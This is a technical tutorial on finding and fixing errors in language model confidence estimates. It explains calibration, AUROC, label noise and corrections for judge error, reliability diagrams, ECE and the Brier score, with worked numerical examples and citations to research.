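# Tools for finding and fixing errors in language model uncertainty estimates

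## What an uncertainty estimate claims and how it can be wrong

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. The text is usually fluent whether or not it is true, so people who rely on the answers want some indication of which ones to trust. A confidence estimate is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that an answer is correct. It can help decide which answers to accept, which to send to a human expert, and when a system should decline to answer.

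An estimate of 0.9 means that, among many answers given that estimate, about nine in ten should be right. A single answer is not enough to check the estimate, because both a right answer and a wrong one are compatible with 0.9.

### Where the number comes from

There are five common sources, and they differ a good deal in what they require.

| Source | Access it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
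| Token probabilities | The probability of each output token | Nothing beyond the answer itself |
| True-or-false self-check | The probability of one further token, or repeated sampling of the verdict | A short extra query per answer |
| Verbalized confidence | Text output only | A few extra tokens |
| Sampling agreement | Text output only | Ten to fifty full answers per question, plus a step that groups them by meaning |
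| Probe on activations | The inside of the network | Labelled answers for training, then very little per answer |

Generating an answer already produces a probability for each token. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71. Neither number is obviously the probability that the answer is correct. A model may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so each wording can have a low probability even when their total is close to 1. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter, and much of the early evidence comes from them.

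Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced the self-check in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The confidence estimate is the probability the model assigns to "true", which they call P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 0.5. Adding examples helped, mainly by improving calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before the check also helped on short answers, though less on code and worked mathematics.

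Verbalized confidence comes from asking the model how confident it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, prompted models for a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0. In another version, the models chose from phrases such as "almost certain", which the researchers turned into numbers using a survey of 123 people. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, also had a second model score the hedging words in each response, which takes extra compute.

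Sampling agreement estimates confidence from repeated answers to the same question. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 responses per question, reduced each to a short standard answer, and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 amount to "Paris", the confidence is 0.70. Tian and colleagues used ten samples after finding that twenty brought no meaningful improvement.

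A probe is a small classifier that reads the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to its output. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard linear form

p(correct) = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the vector of activations at one layer, σ is the logistic function that maps any number into the range 0 to 1, and training on labelled answers sets w and b. Kadavath and colleagues built a relative of this, an extra output on the model that predicts P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They trained it, along with the rest of the model, on 30 sampled answers per question.

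These sources can disagree about the same answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated verbalized confidence, or the reverse. A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which number is too high.

### Calibration and discrimination

The standard definition of calibration for neural networks is the one that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave for classifiers:

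P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.8, we expect 80 to be right. The model is overconfident at that level if fewer are right and underconfident if more are.

Discrimination, a separate property, is how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

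Calibration and the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones can each exist without the other. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 700 right, and reports a confidence of 0.70 every time. Its calibration is perfect because exactly 70% of its answers are correct. But its AUROC is 0.5 because correct and incorrect answers all have the same confidence. If someone has time to check 500 of the answers, the scores don't help them choose which ones, and they will find 150 of the 300 errors on average.

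A second model has the same 700 correct answers, but it reports 0.95 on half the questions, where it is right 95% of the time, and 0.45 on the other half, where it is right 45% of the time. It is also perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is about 0.80, and a reviewer who checks the 500 low-confidence answers finds 275 of the 300 errors. A calibration score alone cannot distinguish these two models, although the second is far more useful. Conversely, a model that gave 0.52 to every correct answer and 0.51 to every incorrect one would have an AUROC of 1 but very poor calibration. That defect is easier to repair than a constant score, because a simple conversion of the scores would fix the calibration, whereas no conversion can rank answers that all have the same score.

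Calibration also holds only relative to a set of questions, so calling a model "calibrated" is not very informative without specifying the questions. The constant model, unchanged, would be overconfident by 30 points on a harder set where it is right 40% of the time. Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a guess and a probability on three question sets and computed the expected calibration error (ECE), roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The ECE was 0.024 on TriviaQA (trivia), 0.201 on science exam questions, and 0.350 on TruthfulQA, whose questions draw on common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK), when trained only on trivia, was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks.

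### One answer or all possible answers

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence from uncertainty, which people often treat as simple opposites. Confidence is the probability that a specific answer is correct, and is needed for accepting or ranking answers. Uncertainty is the spread of belief over all possible answers, and is more relevant to deciding whether to abstain or look something up. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes a score for a question-answer pair from a score for the question alone.

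Suppose we sample 50 answers from a model to each of two questions about dates. For the first question, 25 answers are 1912 and 25 are 1913. For the second, 25 are 1912 and the other 25 are each a different year. Sampling agreement gives 1912 a confidence of 0.5 in both cases, but entropy, a common measure of spread, is 1 bit for the first question and about 3.3 bits for the second. Entropy is not a probability, so the definition of calibration above does not apply to it, but we can still check whether it tends to be higher on questions the model gets wrong.

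A model's answers can vary widely even when it knows the subject. Asked to name a prime number below 100, it may give two dozen different answers, all correct. Kang and colleagues use the traditional terms aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variability in the data itself, including questions with several valid answers, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model does not know. They tie false answers to epistemic uncertainty, but counting how often samples agree does not separate the two kinds.

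Sampling agreement can also mislead a user who receives only one response. Nakkiran and colleagues define it as the confidence in the most common answer among the samples, and they score that answer for correctness. The user may have received a different answer, to which that confidence doesn't apply.

### Four places where an error can arise

If a test finds that answers with confidence 0.9 are right only 80% of the time, the fault may lie in the model's internal signal, the method that extracts it, the correctness labels, or the statistic used in the test.

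If the internal signal is poor, the network contains little information that separates the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a possible example. The study applied linear probes to the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, just before it answered multiple-choice questions. The probes explained up to 39% of the variance in the confidence the model then stated, but they predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.59. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. If the information really is absent, rewording the prompt will not supply it.

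In other cases the model contains information about its accuracy, but the extraction method loses it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) applied probes to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and explained up to 55% of the variance in its actual accuracy and 85% of the variance in its verbalized confidence. The two probes relied on perpendicular directions in the activations, which suggests that the model's stated confidence depends little on its internal information about accuracy. Calibration also depends on how the request is worded. For GPT-3.5 on science questions, Tian and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.234 when they asked for a guess and a probability together, 0.340 when they asked for the probability in a second turn, and 0.065 when they asked for four guesses with a probability for each. Some of the difference may reflect changes in the answers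 themselves.

Errors in the correctness labels can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Tian and colleagues found it hard to mark answers, especially when a data set listed only one accepted answer and no rephrasings. They used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 to judge equivalence because exact matching would have rejected too many good answers. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a set of answers with 0.9 confidence, 90% of them are right. A marking rule that rejects one in ten correct answers and accepts no wrong ones would record an accuracy of 81%, making the model appear overconfident by nine percentage points.

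Finally, the statistic alone can create a gap between confidence and accuracy. Guo and colleagues note that the probability in their definition can't be calculated exactly from a finite sample, because confidence varies continuously. In practice, researchers group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Chance has a large effect on small groups. With 20 answers at a true accuracy of 80%, the observed accuracy will miss 80% by about seven points on average. The result also depends on which statistic is used. The constant model has zero calibration error, but its AUROC is no better than chance.

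It makes sense to check the labels and the statistic first, since that requires only the recorded data and no access to the model. Skipping this check can make accurate scores wrong. For example, adjusting the scores to match the faulty marking rule above would change an accurate 0.9 to an inaccurate 0.81.

### Findings before 2025 and how they have aged

Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that neural networks had become worse calibrated as they became more accurate. On a standard set of small images, an old 5-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, but a 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its own accuracy. Making a network deeper or wider increased its calibration error.

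Five years later, Kadavath and colleagues found the opposite trend in language models. Across sizes from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, calibration on multiple-choice questions generally improved with size, provided the prompt listed the options by letter. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that, on part of a multiple-choice exam benchmark, GPT-4 was highly calibrated before post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and much less so after it. In the same year, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that on US medical licensing questions, answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time for GPT-4 and 55% of the time for GPT-3.5. To get around the loss of calibration from post-training, Tian and colleagues used verbalized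 confidence, which in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude was typically better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, often with about half the ECE.

The link between size and overconfidence found in 2017 has not carried over to language models. Tao and colleagues tested 80 language models on a harder multiple-choice benchmark and found that larger models were generally better calibrated, though the gains levelled off. Small models can also be well calibrated. In more than 650 experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all base models (those without post-training), including models below a billion parameters, were well calibrated by sampling agreement when they answered directly. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of verbalized confidence in frontier models, found that some newer models were worse calibrated than older ones.

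Later evidence on post-training conflicts. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by how often a model's sampled answers agreed, and found many post-trained models overconfident. Tao and colleagues used token probabilities and two forms of verbalized confidence, and found that post-trained Qwen3 models had better calibration and discrimination than their base versions. Both results may well be right, since the studies used different questions and different sources of confidence, but they show that post-training does not always ruin calibration.

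The advantage of verbalized confidence has probably held up least well. It was already inconsistent for Llama-2-70B-Chat, the only open model Tian and colleagues compared. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites later work in which token probabilities did better on less common questions and sampling agreement did better than verbalized confidence. It also shows that which method does best can change with the measurement procedure, even when the answers stay the same.

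Step-by-step reasoning has a similarly mixed record. In 2023, it did not noticeably improve verbalized confidence for GPT-3.5. Tao and colleagues found that models with a reasoning mode were better calibrated than those without. But Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning before answering made sampling agreement too low for base models on mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but only a weak plurality of samples gave it.

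## Collecting confidence scores and judging answers

A calibration test starts from a table with one row per question, containing the question, the model's answer, its confidence and a correctness label. It also helps to store the full response, the score exactly as the model wrote it, the prompt and the model version, because once the rows are averaged, a mistake in filling in the table looks just like a mistake by the model.

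| Question | Answer | Score as written | Confidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? | Geoffrey Hinton | 93 | 0.93 | incorrect |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | 95% | 0.95 | correct |
| Who designed the old town library? | I can't confirm that | 90 | none | not attempted |
| When did the Titanic sink? | 1912 | "very high" | none | correct |

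*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) gives the first row as an example of overconfidence. The right answer is Michio Sugeno. The other three rows are hypothetical.

### Choosing the questions

Calibration depends on the questions asked, so a published figure is a poor guide to a model's calibration in a particular product. If the product already has users, a random sample of their questions is a better test set.

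The sample needs to be random. Conversations that users complained about are easy to find, but they contain a higher share of errors than usual. Suppose answers with confidence 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and wrong answers are five times as likely as right ones to enter the sample. Then the sample contains 50 wrong answers for every 90 right ones, and the measured accuracy is 64%. Repeated questions should stay in proportion to how often people ask them. Testers who want more examples of a rare but important topic can oversample it, as long as they reduce its weight when computing overall figures. For example, a question drawn at ten times the usual rate should count one tenth as much as the others. If a question came in the middle of a conversation, the table should also include the earlier turns.

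### Fixing the prompt and settings

Small changes in the request's wording can greatly change measured calibration, as Tian and colleagues found for GPT-3.5. So the prompt, confidence scale, model version, reasoning setting and any tools should match the system under test and stay fixed for the whole run.

A tool can request the confidence together with the answer or afterwards. A later request can't alter the answer, but it requires another model call. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives a complete prompt for a later request. The prompt asks for an integer from 0 to 100, explains what 0, 70 and 100 mean, forbids any other output, and specifies a final line that starts with "Confidence:". A program then takes the integer after the last such marker and divides it by 100. The prompt is clear, though mentioning 70 might draw some scores towards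 70.

Users must also choose a temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, which suits a single verbalized score but makes agreement between samples useless as a measure of confidence. Some interfaces don't let users set the temperature. For example, LiteLLM, a software library that gives many companies' models a common interface, lists GPT-6 Astra as accepting no temperature setting while reasoning is on.

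### Rounded scores, missing scores and refusals

Models use very little of the 0–100 scale when they give confidence scores. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of exactly 100 on 68% of questions, and got 79% of those questions right. GPT-5.2 most often gave a score of 95, and got 85% of the questions with that score right.

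Each of these values, such as 95, is better treated as the name of a category whose accuracy the test will measure. Smoothing the values or adding random noise to make them look continuous would be a mistake. The test may measure accuracy quite precisely at 95 but provide almost no information about accuracy at 60.

Dai and Wang recommend a 0–20 scale instead of 0–100. Their measure of how efficiently confidence separates right from wrong answers was higher on the 0–20 scale for every model, rising from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. The advantage persisted at higher temperatures for both of these models. But the measure is a ratio of two statistics computed from the same confidence scores at different thresholds, so it is hard to tell how much a user would gain. Unusual scales are a worse choice, since up to 21% of a model's scores fell clearly outside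 the range when the prompt specified 3 to 38, compared with none on the standard scale.

A parser needs rules for ambiguous or invalid scores before the run starts. If the scale is 0 to 100, "1" means 0.01, but a parser that also accepts decimals may read it as certainty. A reply of 90 on a 0–20 scale probably means the model used the more familiar 0–100 scale, so it is safer to record the score as missing than to reduce it to 20. Replacing missing scores with 0.5 creates scores the model never gave. Dropping them without reporting it can also mislead, because a model may fail to follow the format more often on hard questions. Testers can check for this by comparing the accuracy of answers with and without a usable score.

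Refusals need their own label. Chhikara had GPT-4o-mini label each reply as correct, incorrect, or "not attempted", which covers vague or evasive replies that contain no error. On SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions, the share of replies labeled "not attempted" ranged from 4% for Qwen-qwq-32b to 33% for Gemma2-9b. When Chhikara had each model label its own answers, the smaller ones often misjudged responses or avoided the "not attempted" label even when there was no valid answer.

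The

 way a tester scores refusals can greatly change the results. Suppose a model refuses 300 of 1,000 questions, answers the other 700 with a confidence of 0.70 each, and gets 490 right. On the questions it attempted, it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.5. If the tester counts the refusals as wrong answers with confidence 0.70, accuracy falls to 49% and the model appears overconfident by 21 points. If the tester counts them as wrong answers with confidence 0, calibration still looks perfect but the AUROC rises to 0.79, although the scores are no better at separating right from wrong among the attempted answers. The clearest practice is to report the refusal rate and compute calibration only on attempted questions. Even then, a model that refuses hard questions is tested on easier ones, so a comparison of two models should include results on the questions both attempted.

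### Turning words into numbers

A model may express its confidence with a word like "probably" instead of a number. Researchers usually convert such phrases with a lookup table that assigns one probability to each, like the survey-based table that Tian and colleagues used. If the model writes freely instead of choosing from a fixed list, someone must also decide which claim each phrase applies to. For example, "It was probably 1912, and certainly before the war" contains two claims with different confidence. Tao and colleagues used a second model for this step, which adds another possible source of error.

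The numbers could instead come from the model's own record. Suppose people on average read "probably" as 0.70, but the model's answers containing "probably" are right 85% of the time. With the survey's number, the model looks underconfident by 15 points. With a table fitted to its record, "probably" becomes 0.85 and the gap disappears. The survey's number is the better choice if people will read the answers, because it tests whether the words will give them the right impression. Fitting a table is a form of recalibration. It is suitable when only software will use the result, and the table needs testing on answers not used in the fitting. Neither method captures disagreement among readers. An average of 0.70 could come from half of them reading "probably" as 0.55 and half reading it as 0.85.

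### Which commercial interfaces return token probabilities

Token probabilities avoid the parsing problem, but many commercial models no longer return them. The feature is usually called "logprobs" because interfaces return the logarithms of the probabilities.

OpenAI's technical reference page *Create chat completion* warns that the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. GPT-5 models can return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models," according to the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on the company's developer forum. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return logprobs only with reasoning switched off. Even then, a developer reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the logprobs list came back empty when the request also required a fixed JSON format.

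Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software library, lists the logprobs field as always empty. Dong (2025) announced logprobs support for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. But a user reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that two Gemini Pro models had begun to reject requests for logprobs that day. Another user reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.6 Flash did not return them either, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

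These user reports concern models older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and support for token probabilities can evidently change overnight, so it makes sense to send a trial request to the exact model before planning a test around them. If token probabilities are available only with reasoning turned off, the test measures the model without reasoning, and the result may not apply to users who get the version with reasoning.

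### Deciding whether an answer is right

A program can judge multiple-choice answers by comparing letters, and code by running tests. Judging free text requires a rule for deciding whether an answer such as "The capital of France is Paris" matches the reference answer "Paris". Researchers call such a rule a correctness function.

Many of these functions count shared words. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. Here that is just "Paris", which is all of the reference (a recall of 1) but only one sixth of the answer (a precision of 0.17). The F1 score, which is usually used to combine the two, is 0.29. A common threshold of 0.5 would count this correct answer as wrong, although "Paris" alone would have scored 1. Other functions compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, or use another language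 model as a judge.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of correctness function matters. They scored 8 uncertainty methods with 7 correctness functions, using 4 question sets and 4 models of about 7 billion parameters. Changing only the correctness function changed which uncertainty methods ranked best. To find out which functions to trust, they had four people label each of 450 answers. Language models used as judges agreed best with the human labels. The word-counting and embedding functions mostly did poorly. Their agreement depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold varied between tasks.

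The human labels can also be wrong, because annotators had to decide whether each answer meant the same as the reference without using their own knowledge. Even a careful annotator would give a wrong label if the reference was wrong.

### Label errors that favour one method

Errors in the labels need not spoil a comparison between methods. Let α be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and β the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If, among answers that are truly right, and likewise among those that are truly wrong, the marking errors have nothing to do with the confidence score, the derivation by Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

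measured AUROC − 0.5 = (α + β − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

With α and β both at 0.9, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74, and one with 0.70 has 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, but their order stays the same as long as α + β is greater than 1. Independent errors do not favour any method. Santilli and colleagues call the measured value "unbiased" in their main text, which is misleading because their appendix shows the shift towards 0.5.

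Answer length is the main example of something that affects both the confidence score and the marking. Longer answers tend to have a lower product of token probabilities, and ROUGE-L's F1 score tends to mark them wrong. Confidence and marking then agree partly because both depend on length.

Suppose a confidence score depends only on answer length, and is high for short answers and low for long ones. Of 50 short and 50 long answers, 30 of each are correct, so the true AUROC is 0.5. If the marking rule rejects half of the correct long answers and makes no other mistakes, it marks 30 short and 15 long answers right, and 20 short and 35 long ones wrong. The measured AUROC is then 0.65, even though the score contains no information about correctness.

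In experiments by Santilli and colleagues, answer length was competitive as an uncertainty score under the word-counting and embedding functions but ranked last under the model judges. Length is only one factor that could affect both the confidence score and the judgment. Rare words, for example, could lower a model's confidence and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. Using the same model to supply confidence scores and judge answers is also risky, because a misconception could make it confident in a wrong answer and then lead it to mark that answer right.

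Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, showed how far a researcher could exploit this freedom. For each uncertainty method, they picked the correctness function that made it look best and counted how often the method ranked in the top three. Perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability per token, ranked there in 13% of cases under an average of several model judges and 44% under the most favourable function. The lowest single token probability rose from 13% to 50%, and even answer length rose from 31% to 56%. A claim that a new method beats the others is therefore weak if it rests on one correctness function, especially one that the researchers chose after seeing the results.

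Their remedy is to compute the AUROC separately with several judges and prompts, then average the results. Using four judges instead of one roughly halved the random variation, and using more than about ten helped little. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share. In one task, the model had to write text that satisfied given constraints, which a program could check exactly. Most judges failed to reproduce the ranking of methods based on the program's checks. They tended to miss that a valid text could be completely different from the reference, unless the prompt took this into account.

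### Correcting for a judge's errors

Calibration is more fragile than AUROC here, because even errors that are independent of confidence distort it. Consider a judge that marks 95% of right answers right and 80% of wrong answers wrong. If the true accuracy in a group of answers is t, the judge marks right 0.95 of the share t and 0.20 of the share 1 − t:

measured = 0.95t + 0.20(1 − t) = 0.20 + 0.75t.

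A perfectly calibrated model, whose true accuracy equals its confidence, then appears as follows.

| Confidence and true accuracy | Measured accuracy | How the model looks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.425 | underconfident by 12.5 points |
| 0.6 | 0.650 | underconfident by 5 points |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | calibrated |
| 0.9 | 0.875 | overconfident by 2.5 points |
| 1.0 | 0.950 | overconfident by 5 points |

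The judge's main mistake is accepting wrong answers at low confidence, where most answers are wrong, and rejecting right answers at high confidence, where most are right. These mistakes are hard to detect from overall accuracy. For example, if half the answers have confidence 0.6 and half have 0.9, the accuracy measured by the judge is 76% instead of the true 75%.

Solving the equation for t gives the correction:

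t = (measured − 0.20) / 0.75.

This correction turns 0.65 back into 0.60 and 0.875 into 0.90. In general, if the judge marks a share *a* of wrong answers and a share *b* of right answers as right, the true share of right answers is *t* = (measured − *a*)/(*b* − *a*), where "measured" is the share the judge marks as right. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula for a single overall rate, where it is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that it also works separately at each confidence level, as a calibration test requires. The formula corrects the rate for a group but does not show which labels in the group are wrong.

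To estimate a and b, people have to label a sample of the answers the judge has marked, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes. They should label each answer before seeing the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tested whether models recommend items missing from a catalogue, reports that its labelling form showed people the verdict, which biased them towards it.

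For the correction to work, the judge must do better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, and preferably much better. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when b − a is small. With b at 0.6 and a at 0.5, the correction multiplies any chance error in the measured accuracy by ten.

A more common problem is too few human labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) concludes that 48 human-checked rows for each condition were not enough for a precise corrected figure. For example, if 24 of 48 answers are wrong and the judge's true rate of accepting wrong answers is 0.20, the estimate of that rate has a standard error of about 0.08, so it could easily be 0.12 or 0.28. A measured accuracy of 0.65 would be corrected to 0.64 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. In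 the catalogue study, one estimate rested on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero. The final result should therefore reflect the uncertainty in a and b. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this with 10,000 simulation rounds, each of which resamples the data, draws new error rates for the judge and reapplies the formula.

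The most serious failure, and one that is harder to detect, occurs when the judge's error rates vary with confidence, because the formula assumes they are constant. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers overall but 40% of those given with confidence 0.9, perhaps because they sound more plausible. If the true accuracy at that level is 0.90, the measured accuracy is 0.895 and the "corrected" value is 0.927, which is further from the truth. Error rates can also differ between topics. The judge in the catalogue study had an error rate of 0.023 on films from MovieLens and 0.218 on Amazon products. Checking a and b separately for high and low confidence, and for each main topic, is safer but requires more human labels. Rates estimated on one model's answers also may not hold for another's.

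Hanada and Futami show that adding more annotators does not generally remove the bias from noisy labels, whether the labels are averaged or combined by majority vote. They can estimate the error rates without any true labels, but only with at least three annotators whose mistakes are independent given the true answer. That independence seems doubtful for language model judges with similar training. In Hanada and Futami's experiments with simulated annotators on US income data, adjusting a predictor's scores to match the averaged noisy labels raised the true ECE from 0.066 to 0.092, while adjusting them to corrected labels lowered it to 0.008.

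### Questions on which people disagree

Careful people disagree about the answers to some questions. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, on each of which 60% of people choose one answer and 40% choose another, and always give the majority answer with confidence 0.6. If the label is the majority vote, the model is right on all 100 and looks underconfident by 40 points. If the label is the opinion of one randomly chosen person, the model is right about 60% of the time and looks calibrated. Testers have to decide whether confidence should predict agreement with the majority or with a random person. Agreement with a random person is often more informative for a disputed judgement, such as whether a comment is offensive, but not for a date on which people disagree because some are mistaken.

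*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured what information majority labels can leave out. It used images with about 51 human labels each, and ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Dogah adjusted each model by temperature scaling, which uses one fitted number to make all the model's probabilities more or less extreme. Dogah fitted this number once to single labels and once to the full distribution of human answers, then used a form of the Brier score to compare the model's probabilities with the human distribution on new examples.

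Fitting to single labels was worse in all nine combinations of model and data, by 0.002 to 0.134. The difference averaged 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language. In every case, matching the human distribution required less extreme probabilities.

The language result probably overstates the effect of the labels. Dogah fitted the single-label version on a separate validation set but the other version on half of the test data, so the second version also had the advantage of being fitted to the kind of example it was tested on. For one model, switching to the second version cut the ECE from 0.241 to 0.041 on part of ChaosNLI, more than a change of label type would easily explain. The language models were also small, with at most 340 million parameters, and were right only 50% to 53% of the time on that part of the data.

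It is still sensible to keep every individual vote in the table, because testers who store only the majority label can't recover the votes later. Disagreement can also reveal a bad question or reference answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest using disagreement among model judges to find such entries and exclude them. Testers who exclude these entries should report results both with and without them, because real users will still ask ambiguous questions.

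## Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

Once every answer has a confidence and a label, a tester can compare confidence with accuracy, one group of answers at a time. Suppose a model gives 200 answers at two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | +0.20 |

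The model is calibrated at 0.6 and overconfident by 20 points at 0.9.

### Drawing a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots each group as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Groups on the diagonal are calibrated, and groups below it are overconfident. Here the 0.6 group is on the diagonal and the 0.9 group is 20 percentage points below it.

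Most sources of confidence produce many different values, so testers usually divide the range into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises plotting each bin at its average confidence instead of at its centre. For example, if nearly all the scores between 0.9 and 1.0 are 0.99, and 96% of those answers are right, a point at 0.95 would suggest slight underconfidence when the model is overconfident by about three percentage points. Verbalized confidence often takes so few values that each can have its own point.

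Each point also needs an error bar. The standard error of a group's accuracy is √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n), which is 0.046 for the 0.9 group. A 95% interval for that group's accuracy runs from about 0.61 to 0.79, which excludes 0.9, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

It also helps to show how many answers are at each confidence level. Nakkiran and colleagues draw a smooth curve instead of separate points and make it thicker where there are more answers. Below it they overlay two histograms of confidence, one for correct answers and one for incorrect ones. If the histograms have the same shape, the confidence scores don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, even if the curve is close to the diagonal.

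### Expected calibration error

ECE summarizes the diagram in one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. In the example, ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10.

ECE uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. It would also be 0.10 if the model were underconfident by 20 points on half its answers. Average confidence minus overall accuracy does show the direction. Here it is 0.75 − 0.65 = +0.10, which indicates overconfidence. But this signed gap can be zero when a model is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others, so it can't replace ECE.

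Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose 100 answers have confidence 0.82 and 92 are right, while another 100 have confidence 0.88 and 78 are right. A single bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.85, so its contribution to ECE is zero. Separating the two scores gives an ECE of 0.10. (Errors on different topics or languages can cancel in the same way, and finer bins do nothing about that.)

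### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is better, and the calculation doesn't require grouping answers into bins. For example, a model might give half its answers with confidence 0.9 and get 70% of them right, and give the other half with confidence 0.6 and get 60% right. At 0.9, each correct answer adds 0.01 and each incorrect one adds 0.81, for an average of 0.25. The average at 0.6 is 0.24, so the overall score is 0.245.

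When all the answers in a group have the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome variance

0.245 = 0.020 − 0.0025 + 0.2275.

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.5 × 0.20² + 0.5 × 0² = 0.020. Changing 0.9 to 0.7 would remove it and lower the Brier score to 0.225.
- Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. The groups are right 70% and 60% of the time, each five points from the overall 65%, so resolution is 0.05² = 0.0025. It is low because the model's two confidence levels barely distinguish easier questions from harder ones. Adjusting the numbers attached to the two groups would not change it.
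- Outcome variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. It depends only on overall accuracy, so it is the same for every confidence method applied to these answers. On a question set where the model is right 95% of the time, it would be only 0.0475. Brier scores from different question sets are therefore hard to compare.

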